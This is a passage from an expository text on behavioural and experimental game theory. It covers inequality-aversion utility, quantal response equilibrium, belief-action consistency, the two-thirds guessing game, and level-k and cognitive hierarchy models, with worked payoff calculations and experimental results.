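The economists Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt proposed a formula for such preferences in 1999. If player i receives x_i and player j receives x_j, then i's utility is

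U_i = x_i − α · max(x_j − x_i, 0) − β · max(x_i − x_j, 0).

Here α measures how much player i dislikes each dollar they are behind, and β how much they dislike each dollar they are ahead. Fehr and Schmidt assumed that α is at least as large as β and that β is below 1. The second assumption means nobody would throw away a dollar just to reduce their lead.

Take a prisoner's dilemma that pays each player $2 for mutual cooperation and $1 for mutual defection, while a lone defector gets $3 and a lone cooperator nothing. If both players have the same α and β, their utilities are:

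| | Cooperate | Defect |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 2, 2 | −3α, 3 − 3β |
| **Defect** | 3 − 3β, −3α | 1, 1 |

Mutual defection is still an equilibrium, because a player who switched to cooperating alone would drop from 1 to −3α. Mutual cooperation is now an equilibrium too if 2 is at least 3 − 3β, that is, if β is at least 1/3. The game is then something like a stag hunt rather than a prisoner's dilemma, since each player wants to cooperate if the other will.

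Nunnari and Pozzi (2022), in *Meta-Analysis of Distributional Preferences Estimates*, combined 289 estimates from 40 articles and found an average α of 0.467 and an average β of 0.331. The average person is therefore almost exactly on the borderline in this game. In the ultimatum game, the formula implies that a responder rejects any share below α/(1 + 2α), which is 24 percent at the average α. This agrees well with observed rejections, but partly because Fehr and Schmidt estimated their parameters from ultimatum games.

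Dhami and al-Nowaihi argue that people's aversion to being ahead, measured by β, is too weak to explain cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma. They calculate that cooperation requires a β of at least 0.67, which is above nearly all the estimates. But they use a version of the formula designed for large populations, which halves the weight on the other player when there are only two. With the two-player formula the minimum is 1/3, well below the β of 0.6 that Fehr and Schmidt assigned to 40 percent of people.

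A form of their doubt remains, however. If p is the probability that the other player cooperates, cooperating is worth 2p − 3α(1 − p) and defecting is worth (3 − 3β)p + (1 − p). A player with α and β both at 0.6 should cooperate only if p is at least 78 percent. Even if the player didn't mind being behind (α = 0), p would have to be at least 56 percent. If only 40 percent of people have such preferences and the rest are selfish, a player with correct beliefs about strangers should defect. The formula can therefore explain cooperation between two people who each know the other is averse to inequality, but it can explain cooperation between strangers only if they overestimate how likely the other is to cooperate.

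### Measuring preferences before the game

Another approach is to find out what people want and then test equilibrium in the game they are actually playing. Brunner, Kauffeldt and Rau (2017), in *Does mutual knowledge of preferences lead to more equilibrium play?*, asked 164 subjects to rank eight pairs of payments, each with one payment to themselves and one to somebody else. Only 55 percent always ranked a pair higher when it gave them more money. Each subject then played four games built from the same payments, once each, with a different opponent each time and no feedback. Half the subjects saw how their opponent had ranked the game's four outcomes.

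The main test used 147 decisions in which the subject's opponent had a dominant strategy and the subject didn't. A subject who saw the opponent's ranking could predict the opponent's choice and respond to it, which is about the simplest kind of strategic reasoning. Subjects played their equilibrium strategy 29 percent of the time when they didn't see the ranking and 51 percent when they did. A later version of the study, as quoted by Wolff, reports an improvement of only 5 to 10 percentage points.

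So disclosure helped, but only to the level of a coin toss. Part of the reason may be that subjects didn't always follow their own preferences. When a subject's own ranking made one strategy dominant, the subject still chose the other about a quarter of the time. It can make sense to hedge against an opponent who might do that. Subjects whose rankings were made public contradicted them hardly more often than the rest, which suggests that misreporting to influence others wasn't a major cause.

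In *Epistemic Experiments*, Healy (2024) measured subjects' numerical utilities, not just their rankings of outcomes. For each outcome of a game, subjects stated what chance of a very good outcome, with a very bad one otherwise, they would value as much as that outcome. They also stated their beliefs about the opponent's choice. In a prisoner's dilemma, 30 percent cooperated, and about half of the cooperators chose a best response given their stated utilities and beliefs. Many of the others cooperated even though their stated utilities made defection dominant. Healy thinks they valued the act of cooperating regardless of its results. They may instead have misstated their utilities, and it is hard to tell from the data which explanation is right.

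Unselfish players also change what selfish ones should do. In the centipede game, two players alternate between moves, each choosing either to take the larger share of a growing pot, which ends the game, or to pass. By backward induction, a selfish player takes at once. In a version where passing cost little and helped the other player a lot, Healy found that in about 44 percent of the situations he examined, the player to move preferred passing whatever the opponent would do next. Selfish players passed too, because they rightly expected to meet such players, and in the last round of play no game ended in the first three moves. In a version where whoever took got nearly everything, 68 percent of last-round games ended at the first move. Both versions had the same structure of moves, but play differed because the players' utilities did, not because players were worse at backward induction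 in one of them.

Wolff identified equilibria without assuming a formula for utility. Subjects in a public-goods game said how much they would contribute in response to each possible contribution by a partner who had moved first. These answers were binding if the experimenter later selected the task for payment, and Wolff treats them as best responses. A pair of contributions is then an equilibrium if each is that subject's answer to the other. If Ann matches anything Bob gives and Bob matches Ann up to 9 euros, it is an equilibrium for both to give the same amount, whether 0, 3, 6 or 9 euros. If Bob instead never gives anything, the only equilibrium is for both to give nothing.

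This method used other people's answers to predict how contributions would be spread in eight sets of one-shot games. Where there were several equilibria, Wolff assumed that players would choose the one with the highest total payoff. In all eight sets, the predictions were closer to actual contributions than those from selfish equilibrium or from Fehr and Schmidt's published parameters. In one new experiment, the predicted share of people at each contribution level was typically off by about 11 percentage points, compared with 35 for selfish equilibrium.

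The advantage was smaller for individuals. When 152 subjects saw their partner's answers before choosing, the method predicted the exact contribution, out of six possible amounts, 51 percent of the time, compared with 41 percent for selfish equilibrium, excluding cases where a pair's answers yielded no equilibrium. The larger advantage for totals suggests that some individual errors cancel out. The method did better for people who trusted that others' stated answers were stable, reaching 65 percent among those whose own answers were also stable, as one would expect if shared knowledge of preferences matters.

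### Evidential reasoning

Dhami and al-Nowaihi suggest that many players cooperate not from unselfish preferences but because they care about their own payoff and use evidential reasoning, treating their own choice as evidence of what similar people will do. They describe each player's beliefs with a function that gives a prediction of the other player's choice for each strategy the player might choose. A conventional player's prediction is the same for every strategy. At the other extreme, a player expects a like-minded opponent to make the same choice they do. In the $3 prisoner's dilemma, that player expects 2 from cooperating and 1 from defecting, so cooperation is better.

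A player who reasons this way knows that their choice doesn't cause the other player's. Dhami and al-Nowaihi accept that the reasoning is not fully rational and offer it as a description of a common bias. People do see themselves as typical. In one experiment, researchers asked students to walk around campus wearing a board that read "REPENT". Those who agreed thought that 63.5 percent of their peers would agree, while those who refused thought that 76.7 percent would refuse. In prisoner's dilemmas, cooperators put the chance that the other player will cooperate at 60 to 70 percent, and defectors are about equally confident that the other will defect.

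These numbers are too low to support the explanation, at least in the $3 game. If a player expects the other player to match their choice with probability m, cooperating is worth 2m and defecting is worth 3(1 − m) + m, so cooperating is worth more only if m is above 75 percent. In the experiments by Gächter and colleagues, m must be above 63 percent in the version most favorable to cooperation, a threshold within the reported range. In the least favorable version it must be above 88 percent, yet between 28 and 53 percent of players cooperated. The theory does correctly imply that cooperation rises with the gain from mutual cooperation.

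Another explanation for the link between choices and beliefs is that people cooperate *because* they expect others to. Evidential reasoning can't explain cooperation by a player who already knows what the other has done, since the player's own choice is then no evidence about it. Yet in Wolff's game many people still respond to a high contribution with a high one, and Dhami and al-Nowaihi themselves regard conditional reciprocity as a convincing explanation of public-goods games. However, Healy found that choices that contradicted people's own utilities and beliefs became much rarer when players moved one after the other. Evidential reasoning could explain this, but so could discomfort with not knowing what the other player will do. Evidential reasoning probably accounts for some of the cooperation that preferences leave unexplained, but the evidence that it is the main cause is weak.

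### Can adjustable preferences ever be wrong?

An experimenter who chooses the utilities after seeing the data can make equilibrium fit almost any result, and so can a theorist who defines utility by behavior. James Andreoni and Larry Samuelson, whom Wolff quotes, worried about researchers who have "fortuitously constructed preferences that happen to match some experimental observations."

The charge is right if a researcher infers preferences from the choices they are supposed to explain, but not if the researcher fixes the preferences first and then predicts new choices. Wolff's predictions could have failed, and some rival predictions did. When Wolff estimated each subject's α and β from a separate task of dividing money, the resulting predictions of individual contributions were right 41 percent of the time, no better than predictions that assumed everyone was selfish. An earlier version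 of the meta-analysis by Nunnari and Pozzi found that estimates of α and β vary with the task and the subjects. So the formula can be refuted, but it doesn't describe stable individual traits very well.

A more general problem is that preferences can depend on the game itself. Responders care about what the proposer could have offered, so a researcher can't measure their preferences over a 90/10 split once and use them in every game. This dependence also undermines a standard shortcut in backward induction, analyzing the end of a game as if it were a separate game. Weibull guessed that most people would take 10 and leave 90 to a stranger if nobody had made them an offer, though many reject the same split from a proposer.

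A player's preferences can also depend on the other player's. Weibull imagines two people who are each generous if the other is generous and selfish if the other is selfish. The same rules and money then give two different games, and the money doesn't determine which one they are playing. There may even be no consistent game, as when a younger sibling wants whatever the older one wants and the older one always wants to be different. Weibull suggested having subjects rank the outcomes, showing them each other's rankings, and asking again until nobody changes their mind. If their rankings never settle, the experimenter can't write down a payoff table to test.

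He expected this kind of dependence to be rare in most economic applications and unusually strong in the ultimatum game and similar games, which experimenters have studied most. In Brunner and colleagues' games, subjects acted against the ranking they had stated earlier in the same session 26 percent of the time when they saw their opponent's ranking and 24 percent of the time when they didn't. Learning the opponent's preferences therefore doesn't seem to have changed the subjects' own.

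## Do players choose their best response?

Even when the payoff table is right, equilibrium requires each player to choose a best response to what they expect the others to do, however small its advantage. A player who expects one of two actions to earn a cent more must choose it every time, just as if it earned a hundred dollars more. People don't usually behave this way. When asked which of two lights is brighter, they rarely go wrong if one is much brighter, but they come closer to guessing as the difference shrinks. If choices in games work like that, players will often miss their best response when they lose little by missing it, and equilibrium predictions may be wrong by far more than the size of these mistakes.

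### Changing one payoff

Goeree and Holt (2001), in *Ten Little Treasures of Game Theory and Ten Intuitive Contradictions*, had University of Virginia students play a series of games once each for money. Each game had a "treasure" version, where equilibrium predicted play well, and a "contradiction" version, where they had changed a payoff and the prediction failed. The students came in groups of ten and first played another game for ten rounds, with a new partner each time, so they already knew how such experiments work. Goeree and Holt alternated which version came first and placed other games between the two. Because the same people played both versions, general confusion about laboratory games can't explain why equilibrium predicted play well in only one.

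One of the games was the traveler's dilemma, which the economist Kaushik Basu devised. An airline has lost identical antiques belonging to two travelers, and each must claim between 180 and 300 cents without consulting the other. The airline pays both the lower claim, then transfers a penalty from whoever claimed more to whoever claimed less. With a penalty of 5 cents, travelers who claim 210 and 250 cents receive 215 and 205.

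A traveler who knew the other's claim would do best to claim one cent less. So nobody should claim 300, which means nobody should claim 299 either, and 120 such steps lead down to 180, the only equilibrium and the only rationalizable claim. This argument holds for any penalty above one cent.

The size of the penalty greatly affected the subjects' claims. Fifty subjects played once with a penalty of 180 and once with a penalty of 5. With the high penalty, close to 80 percent claimed 180, and the average claim was 201. With the low penalty, about the same share claimed 300, at the opposite end of the range, and the average was 280. Repetition didn't bring the claims down.

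The penalty determines how much a player loses by guessing wrong about the other's claim. Suppose, rounding the results, that four in five players claim 300 and the rest claim 180. With a penalty of 5, a claim of 300 then earns 275 cents on average, 299 earns 278, and the equilibrium claim of 180 earns only 184. Most subjects therefore earned about 3 cents less than the best response to what the others actually did, while anyone who followed the equilibrium earned over 90 cents less. With a penalty of 180, if four in five claim 180 and the rest claim 300, a claim of 180 earns 216 and a claim of 300 earns 60.

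The traveler's dilemma requires a long chain of reasoning, but Goeree and Holt found a similar failure in matching pennies, which doesn't. Their version had these payoffs in cents, with the row player's first:

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| **Top** | 80, 40 | 40, 80 |
| **Bottom** | 40, 80 | 80, 40 |

The only equilibrium is for both players to choose each action half the time. Now raise Row's payoff at Top–Left from 80 to 320. If p is the probability of Left, Top earns Row 320p + 40(1 − p), or 40 + 280p, and Bottom earns 40p + 80(1 − p), or 80 − 40p. These are equal when p = 1/8. If q is the probability of Top, Left earns Column 80 − 40q and Right earns 40 + 40q, and these are equal when q = 1/2. In equilibrium, then, Row still plays Top 50 percent of the time, and Column plays Left 12.5 percent. Like the heavier penalty in the audit game, the higher payoff should change only the other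 player's behavior. Goeree and Holt also tried lowering the payoff to 44:

| Row's payoff at Top–Left | Top, equilibrium | Top, observed | Left, equilibrium | Left, observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 50% | 48% | 50% | 48% |
| 320 | 50% | 96% | 12.5% | 16% |
| 44 | 50% | 8% | 91% | 80% |

The column players came close to the equilibrium in all three games, but the row players came close only in the symmetric one. In the other two, the row players favored the large payoff and avoided the small one, as almost anyone who hadn't studied game theory would expect.

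In the game with the 320 payoff, 24 of the 25 row players chose Top and four of the 25 column players chose Left. Against those column choices, Top earned 85 cents on average and Bottom 74. Against those row choices, Right earned 78 cents on average and Left 42. So 45 of the 50 players chose a best response to what the other side actually did. The result still isn't an equilibrium, because Top was the better choice only because four column players chose Left, which was not their best response. If only three had chosen Left, Bottom would have earned a cent or two more than Top. A few mistakes on one side can therefore make it a best response for the other side to play far from equilibrium.

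### Equilibrium with errors

McKelvey and Palfrey (1995), in *Quantal response equilibria for normal form games*, built this possibility into the definition of equilibrium. In a quantal response equilibrium, players make errors, costlier errors are rarer, and everyone's beliefs allow correctly for everyone's errors. In the usual version, known as logit, a player chooses action a with probability

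P(a) = exp(π_a / μ) / Σ_b exp(π_b / μ).

Here π_a is the expected payoff of action a against the other players' actual probabilities, the sum runs over all the player's actions, and μ measures the size of the errors. If μ is 20 cents, a player choosing between two actions picks the better one 73 percent of the time when its expected payoff is 20 cents higher, and 95 percent of the time when it is 60 cents higher. As μ grows, all actions become close to equally likely. As μ shrinks to zero, choices approach best responses, and the quantal response equilibrium approaches a Nash equilibrium.

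The formula isn't a solution by itself, because the payoffs on the right depend on the probabilities on the left. A quantal response equilibrium is a set of probabilities that reproduces itself, and McKelvey and Palfrey showed that one always exists. In the game with the 320 payoff, Top earns 320p − 40 more than Bottom, and Right earns 80q − 40 more than Left. With μ = 20 the conditions are

q = 1 / (1 + exp(−(320p − 40)/20)) and p = 1 / (1 + exp((80q − 40)/20)).

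The Nash probabilities don't satisfy both conditions. They make both players indifferent, and in this model an indifferent player picks each action half the time. But if Column played Left half the time, Top would earn Row 120 cents more than Bottom, and Row would almost always choose it. Column would then usually avoid Left. The only probabilities that satisfy both conditions are about q = 0.82 for Top and p = 0.22 for Left. Column still plays Left 22 percent of the time, although Right earns 25 cents more. Because of those mistakes, Top earns Row 30 cents more than Bottom, which is enough for Row to choose it 82 percent of the time.

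In the traveler's dilemma the errors build on one another. Suppose the penalty is 5 cents and the opponent means to claim 180 but sometimes slips, claiming any amount from 181 to 300 with equal probability. Claiming 290 instead of 180 earns 5 cents less when the opponent doesn't slip and about 51 cents more when they do. So 290 is the better claim if slips happen more than about 9 percent of the time. A player who sees this claims high on purpose, which gives the opponent a better reason to claim high too. But with a penalty of 180, claiming 180 is best even against someone who picks completely at random. Goeree, Holt and Palfrey (2005) note in *Regular Quantal Response Equilibrium* that in some versions of the game the logit equilibrium puts almost all the probability at the top of the range, while the Nash equilibrium is at the bottom.

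So a single mechanism accounts for both treasures and contradictions, and it predicts the direction of the row players' departures but not their size. In the game with the 320 payoff, 96 percent of row players chose Top, but no value of μ takes that share above about 85 percent. Small errors around correct beliefs can't easily produce a share that high, because Top's expected payoff was only 11 cents higher than Bottom's. Wrong beliefs could, since a row player who thought Left and Right equally likely would value Top at 180 cents and Bottom at 60, and would hardly ever choose Bottom.

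### What counts as an error

The logit formula is one of many ways to describe errors. More generally, one can suppose that each action's payoff gets a random disturbance that averages zero, and that the player picks the action with the highest disturbed payoff. *On the Empirical Content of Quantal Response Equilibrium* (Haile, Hortaçsu and Kosenok, 2007) proved that in any finite game, any pattern of play that gives every action some chance is a quantal response equilibrium for some choice of disturbances. This is true even if the disturbances to different actions must be independent, or if they must all have the same distribution. The model rules out some patterns only when both conditions are required, as in logit.

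Goeree and colleagues give an example in which one player chooses between two options, worth 1 and 2. The player sees the second option's value correctly, but a random disturbance is added to the first. The disturbance is +2 with probability 0.9 and −18 with probability 0.1, so it averages zero. The player therefore sees the first option as worth 3, and picks it over the better one, 90 percent of the time.

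A good fit therefore supports the model only if the model could have fit badly under its assumptions about the disturbances. Haile and colleagues point out that even logit may exclude less than it appears to. In one of McKelvey and Palfrey's games, each player has three actions, one of which is almost never chosen by players who make moderate errors. By varying μ, the theorist can match nearly any division of play between the other two, as long as players choose the equilibrium action at least as often as the remaining one. Researchers have also tended to estimate a new μ for each version of a game, so they miss the best test of the model, which is a comparison between versions.

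Goeree and colleagues had replied to an earlier draft of this argument. They agreed that the theory needs restrictions, and proposed four, which define a regular quantal response equilibrium:

1. Every action has a positive probability.
2. Probabilities change smoothly as expected payoffs change.
3. If one action's expected payoff rises and the others stay the same, the player chooses that action more often.
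4. Of two actions, the player chooses the one with the higher expected payoff more often.

These conditions exclude a great deal without assuming any particular shape for the disturbances. In the game with the 320 payoff, Row must choose Top more than half the time if Left is more likely than 1/8, and Column must choose Left less than half the time if Top is more likely than 1/2. The theory therefore allows Left only between 12.5 and 50 percent and Top only above 50 percent, which is less than a fifth of the possible combinations. The observed frequencies, 96 percent for Top and 16 percent for Left, fall inside this region. The results of the game with the 44 payoff also fall inside the region for that game.

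The conditions also imply that Row plays Top more often when its payoff at Top–Left rises. If Row didn't, Column would have no reason to play Left less often. Top would then earn more than before relative to Bottom, so by the third condition Row would play Top more often, which is a contradiction. Nash equilibrium predicts no change in how often Row plays Top, and the results favor the quantal response prediction.

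Haile and colleagues accept that this version is testable. The fourth condition is easy to check in any game, because an experimenter who has seen how often opponents choose each action can compute what each action earns. The third is harder, because changing one payoff usually changes the opponents' behavior too. Haile and colleagues suggest further tests that hold the distribution of disturbances fixed while payoffs change, so that a theorist can't adjust the distribution to fit each result. *Quantal Response Equilibrium with Symmetry* instead adds symmetry conditions to the four and works out what the stricter theory allows in almost all games with two players and two actions.

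The theory can fail these tests. Gächter and colleagues found that most players cooperated in some one-shot prisoner's dilemmas, which violates the fourth condition if the payoffs are money. Allowing for players' errors therefore doesn't remove the need to get the payoffs right.

Holding μ fixed across games with very different stakes is also a problem. Because only the difference between payoffs matters under logit, a subject who often makes 25-cent errors when choosing between small sums would make them just as often when choosing between hundreds of dollars, and would make almost no larger errors. Goeree and colleagues thought this implausible, and cite an experiment by Susan Laury and Holt in which choices were no less noisy when the stakes rose from several dollars to several hundred. They suggest a formula that uses ratios between payoffs instead of differences.

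### Choices and stated beliefs

Quantal response equilibrium loosens the assumption that players choose best responses but keeps the assumption that their expectations are correct. To test only whether players choose best responses, an experimenter has to know what each player expects. The experimenter can ask subjects to state how likely they think each of the opponent's actions is, usually for a payment that depends on accuracy, and also have them choose an action. The experimenter then checks whether the chosen action has the highest expected payoff given the stated probabilities.

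*Stated Beliefs and Play in Normal-Form Games* (Costa-Gomes and Weizsäcker, 2008) compared subjects' choices with their stated beliefs in 14 one-shot games in which each player had three actions. Subjects seemed to see the games differently when choosing than when stating beliefs, and their stated beliefs reflected deeper strategic thinking than their choices. Only 52 percent of the choices were best responses to the stated beliefs, the lowest of the main figures that *Why Is Belief-Action Consistency so Low?* (Wolff and Folli, 2024) lists from seven studies. The two highest, 75 and 89 percent, come from games with two actions. A blind guess is right half the time in those games, but only a third of the time with three actions. Subjects would reach 52 percent if they best-responded 28 percent of the time and picked at random otherwise.

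Some of the apparent mistakes could come from concern for the other player's earnings. In *Investigating the failure to best respond in experimental games*, Alempaki, Colman and colleagues (2019) allowed for this by asking 100 students at Nottingham to rank the possible pairs of payments in each of eight games with three actions per player. The students also estimated how many of the ten people in the other role would choose each action, then chose their own action with their rankings and estimates still on the screen.

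Even so, only 54 percent of choices were best responses in terms of the subject's own money. Using the subject's own rankings instead raised this to 57 percent. The increase came from the 44 students whose rankings showed a dislike of unequal payments. Their rate rose from 54 to 61 percent. Assuming that subjects were risk-averse did not change the average. Another 94 students played the games without ranking or estimating anything and made much the same choices, so the help with thinking did not change what people chose.

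Rey-Biel (2009), in *Equilibrium Play and Best Response to (Stated) Beliefs in Constant Sum Games*, tried to remove the influence of social preferences by using games in which the two payments always added up to £12. A player in such a game can help the other only by giving up the same amount, so only somebody who valued a stranger's money above their own should depart from selfish play. Eighty students, almost all new to game theory, played ten of these games without feedback. Equilibrium predicted their choices well, whether or not an even split was among the possible outcomes. Wolff and Folli give the rate of best responses as 69 percent, compared with 65 percent for games where the total varied. The 69 percent rate is higher than in most of the other games with three actions, but social preferences can't easily explain the remaining choices, which are nearly a third of the total.

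Alempaki and colleagues found that subjects often missed their best response when the actions were worth about the same, and missed it less often as the loss grew, which is the pattern quantal response equilibrium assumes. Subjects also tended to avoid a best response if it could lead to the lowest payoff in the game. When they did miss, half of them gave up at least £1.80 in expected payoff, in games where the highest payment was £10. But the experimenters paid for only one of the three tasks in one of the eight games, so if every task was equally likely to count, a £1.80 loss reduced a subject's expected earnings by only about 7 pence. Subjects may have had little reason to take more care.

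Asking subjects about their beliefs can also change their choices. In *The Mythology of Game Theory*, McCubbins, Turner and Weller put subjects into groups of ten, gave each $5 and asked whether they would put it into a pot. If all ten contributed, each received $15, and otherwise the contributors lost their money. Contributing is a best response only for someone who thinks there is at least a one in three chance that all nine others will contribute. When subjects chose first and guessed afterwards, 25 percent contributed, and they guessed on average that 3.3 others would. When they guessed first, 43 percent contributed and the average guess was 4.6. Neither average is close to nine, so most contributors were probably not best-responding, unless their own guesses were far above average. The difference between the two orders suggests that some subjects had no settled belief until they were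 asked for one. Alempaki and colleagues found no such effect in their games, so the effect may depend on the game.

Wolff and Folli showed 55 participants four labelled boxes and paid them €7 for choosing a different box from the one a random participant in an earlier experiment had chosen. The earlier choices were fixed, so nobody had to reason about how an opponent would reason. Participants did this 24 times with different labels, and before choosing they saw anything from none to all of the 360 earlier choices. The best response was the box they thought the fewest earlier participants had chosen. Judged by their own stated beliefs, participants chose it about 68 percent of the time, compared with 25 percent for a blind guess. To the researchers' surprise, the amount of information participants had seen made no difference.

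Wolff and Folli's explanation is that a person holds a spread of plausible probabilities rather than a single one, and draws a value from it whenever one is needed. Someone betting on a football match may put the home team's chances at 60 percent during a conversation and at 33 percent on the way home, without learning anything new. A choice and a stated belief may then come from different draws. Information narrows the spread when it agrees with what the person already thought, but can widen it at first when it doesn't. In Wolff and Folli's data, the two effects cancelled out.

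Wolff and Folli checked this by asking some participants for their beliefs again after a seven-second pause, without giving them any new information. Many gave a different answer, and the model predicted when they would. People who were less certain were also more likely to choose an action that didn't match their stated belief, even after Wolff and Folli allowed for how much they would lose by doing so. On this account, a player can choose the best response to what they believe at that moment, honestly state a different belief a minute later, and appear to have made a mistake. Some of the third or half of choices that don't match stated beliefs therefore probably occur because players' expectations about the other player shift, rather than because players fail to act on them.

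## Do players foresee what others will do?

Equilibrium requires everyone's expectations to be correct, so a player who chooses a best response to wrong expectations can still be far from equilibrium. People who meet a game for the first time have no past play to learn from, so they must work out how the others will think. In most games it is hard to tell how far they reason, because several lines of thought lead to the same choice.

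### The guessing game

The guessing game avoids that problem. Each player names a number from 0 to 100, and whoever comes closest to two thirds of the average wins a prize. The target can't be higher than two thirds of 100, so a player can safely rule out every number above 66.7. If everybody does this, the target can't be higher than 44.4, and further steps lower the limit to 29.6, then 19.8, and on toward 0. The only Nash equilibrium is for everyone to choose 0. If some players chose positive numbers, whoever had the highest would be above the target and could improve their chances by going lower. Economists also call the game the beauty contest, because John Maynard Keynes compared the stock market to a newspaper competition in which readers guessed which faces other readers would find prettiest.

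In *Unraveling in Guessing Games*, Nagel (1995) had groups of 15 to 18 people play for 20 German marks, about $13 at the time. The 67 players whose target was two thirds of the average chose 36.7 on average in the first round, and nobody chose 0. Only a tenth went above 67, but the rest don't seem to have got there by ruling out high numbers, because that would have led them to 67 and 44. Instead, almost half the choices were near 33, which is two thirds of 50, or 22, which is two thirds of 33. Players apparently began by imagining that the others would choose at random, which gives an average of 50, and then took two thirds of that once or twice. At most a tenth took three or more such steps. When Nagel changed the target to half the average, or to four thirds of it, the clusters moved as this account implies.

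The best guess in the two-thirds groups would have been about 25, so players who took two steps were nearly right, and anyone who worked out the equilibrium and played it would have lost. Nagel then had the same groups play three more rounds, announcing the results each time. Guesses fell because players started from the previous round's average, but most still reasoned only about two steps from there.

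Readers who entered newspaper and magazine contests had more time, a week or two, and better prizes, such as the pair of transatlantic air tickets offered in Britain. *One, Two, (Three), Infinity* (Nagel, Bosch-Domènech and colleagues, 1999) compares contests in the *Financial Times*, the Spanish business daily *Expansión* and the German science magazine *Spektrum der Wissenschaft*, which drew about 7,900 entries in all. The averages were 18.9, 25.5 and 22.1, so the winning numbers were 13, 17 and 14.7. The *Financial Times* average may have been the lowest partly because its rules included an example in which 20 won. In every contest the most popular choices were about 33, about 22, and the equilibrium of 0 or 1, which roughly 13 percent of readers chose. In groups of economists and students of game theory, 20 to 40 percent chose 0.

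### Stopping short, or expecting others to

A guess of 22 can come from someone who can't reason any further or from someone who could but doesn't expect others to. The German magazine invited readers to explain their choices, and Nagel and colleagues examined 50 entries that described the whole chain of reasoning down to 0. Of these, 21 chose a number from 0 to 1 and 29 chose something higher, usually because they doubted that the other readers would get that far. The winning number was 14.7, but 40 of the 50 chose a number below 10, so most people who found the equilibrium still overestimated how far others would reason. The 21 readers who said they had first tried the game on friends, relatives or school classes did better. Half of them chose a number between 12 and 17, compared with 14 percent of all entrants.

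Doubt about what others will do can't fully explain why people don't choose 0. In a game with only two players, if one chooses 30 and the other 60, the average is 45 and the target is 30. Whenever the two numbers differ, the target is closer to the lower one, so 0 can never lose, and players don't need to predict each other's choices. Camerer, Ho and Chong (2004), in *A Cognitive Hierarchy Model of Games*, report that people choose 0 more often with two players than with three, but much less often than they would if everyone who thought about the game at all saw this. Some players must therefore have missed how the game works.

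The first-round result has held up. In *Revisiting the Intra-Team Communication Method to Elicit Level-k Reasoning in Beauty Contests* (2026), Wang, Ahmed and colleagues had 72 University of Virginia students play the two-thirds game. The students' first suggestions averaged 36.6, almost the same as Nagel's 36.7. The average was 43.9 in a 2014 experiment by Konrad Burchardi and Stefan Penczynski, whose procedure Wang and colleagues followed.

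### Level-k and cognitive hierarchy models

Nagel's explanation led to a general model called level-k. A level-0 player follows a simple rule, usually choosing at random. A level-1 player chooses a best response to level 0, a level-2 player chooses a best response to level 1, and so on. Players above level 0 are rational in the sense that they do what is best given their beliefs about the other players, but those beliefs are wrong.

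In the level-k model, a level-3 player thinks that everyone else is at level 2. Camerer and colleagues found it more plausible that such a player would expect a mixture of the levels below. In their cognitive hierarchy model, the share of players who take k steps of thinking follows the Poisson distribution:

f(k) = e^(−τ) τ^k / k!

Here τ is the average number of steps. The share at each level is τ/k times the share at the level below, so players who take many steps are rare. A player at level k believes that the share of others at a lower level h is

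g_k(h) = f(h) / (f(0) + f(1) + … + f(k−1)).

So players know the relative sizes of the groups below them, but each thinks nobody else reasons as deeply as they do. Camerer and colleagues justify this assumption with evidence that people overrate their own relative skill. The median estimate of τ across 24 sets of guessing-game data was 1.61. Because values between 1 and 2 fit nearly a hundred games, they recommend 1.5 as a default.

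With τ = 1.5, the two models give these guesses in the two-thirds game:

| Level | Share of players | Level-k guess | Cognitive hierarchy guess |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 22% | 50 on average | 50 on average |
| 1 | 33% | 33.3 | 33.3 |
| 2 | 25% | 22.2 | 26.7 |
| 3 | 13% | 14.8 | 23.9 |
| 4 | 5% | 9.9 | 22.8 |

A level-2 player in the cognitive hierarchy model thinks that 40 percent of the others are at level 0 and 60 percent at level 1. The player therefore expects an average of 40 and chooses two thirds of that, 26.7. The model predicts an overall average of 33.5, a little below what Nagel observed and well above the newspaper averages. The two models differ most in their predictions for players who reason many steps ahead. In the level-k model, these players' choices approach 0 and they lose, because their beliefs about the others become less accurate with each step. In the cognitive hierarchy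 model, their beliefs become more accurate, and their choices approach the winning number.

### Failing to foresee a dominant strategy

In both models, a player may also fail to foresee that someone else will choose a dominant strategy, even one that is easy to see from the payoff table.

A made-up game shows how that could happen:

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| **Top** | 60, 30 | 40, 50 |
| **Bottom** | 40, 80 | 20, 20 |

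Top is better than Bottom for Row whatever Column does. A column player who sees this should choose Right, which earns 50 against Top, compared with 30 for Left. A level-1 column player looks only at their own payoffs and expects Row to choose Top and Bottom equally often. Left is then worth 55 and Right 35, so this player chooses Left. A level-2 column player thinks Row will choose Top 80 percent of the time, which makes Right worth 44 and Left 40. If τ is 1.5, the cognitive hierarchy model predicts that 89 percent of row players will choose Top and 45 percent of column players will choose Left.

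A column player might also understand Row's payoffs but doubt that Row will act on them. Left is justified only if the chance of Bottom is more than one in four, and the model predicts Bottom only 11 percent of the time, so doubting Row enough to choose Left would also be a mistake.

Costa-Gomes, Crawford and Broseta (1998), in *Cognition and Behavior in Normal-Form Games*, had people play a series of two-player games with a different partner each time. Most choices matched equilibrium in games that, like the one above, players could solve by one or two rounds of removing dominated strategies. Far fewer did when the solution took three rounds, or when there were no dominated strategies and players had to find a pair of choices that were each the best reply to the other. Many players seemed to anticipate that others would go wrong in the harder games. *Structural Models of Nonequilibrium Strategic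 Thinking* (Crawford, Costa-Gomes and Iriberri, 2012) explains that one or two steps of simple thinking often lead to the equilibrium choice in the easy games, so a correct prediction there doesn't show that anyone reasoned their way to equilibrium.

Limited foresight also helps explain play in the matching pennies game where Goeree and Holt raised one of Row's payoffs to 320. Every row player above level 0 chooses Top, because even a small chance of 320 is worth taking. The cognitive hierarchy model with τ = 1.5 predicts that 89 percent of row players will choose Top, which is closer to the observed 96 percent than the logit quantal response model can get. But the cognitive hierarchy model also predicts that 28 percent of column players will choose Left, and only 16 percent did, so column players foresaw Row's choice better than the model predicts.

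### Looking ahead in sequential games

When players move in turn, the first must foresee what the second will do, like the newcomer in the example of the two shops. Goeree and Holt tested this with a game in which the first player could make a safe choice or a risky one that reduced the second player's earnings. The second player could then give up some earnings to punish the first. Whatever the cost of punishing, the subgame perfect prediction is that the first player takes the risk and the second doesn't punish.

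When punishing cost the second player 40 cents, 88 percent of first players took the risk, and none were punished. When it cost 2 cents, the 25 pairs divided about evenly among three outcomes: the first player played safe, took the risk and was punished, or took the risk and went unpunished. So about half of the second players who could punish did. The first players who played safe had predicted the second players' behavior better than the theory, which wrongly assumed that a person will always refuse to pay 2 cents for revenge.

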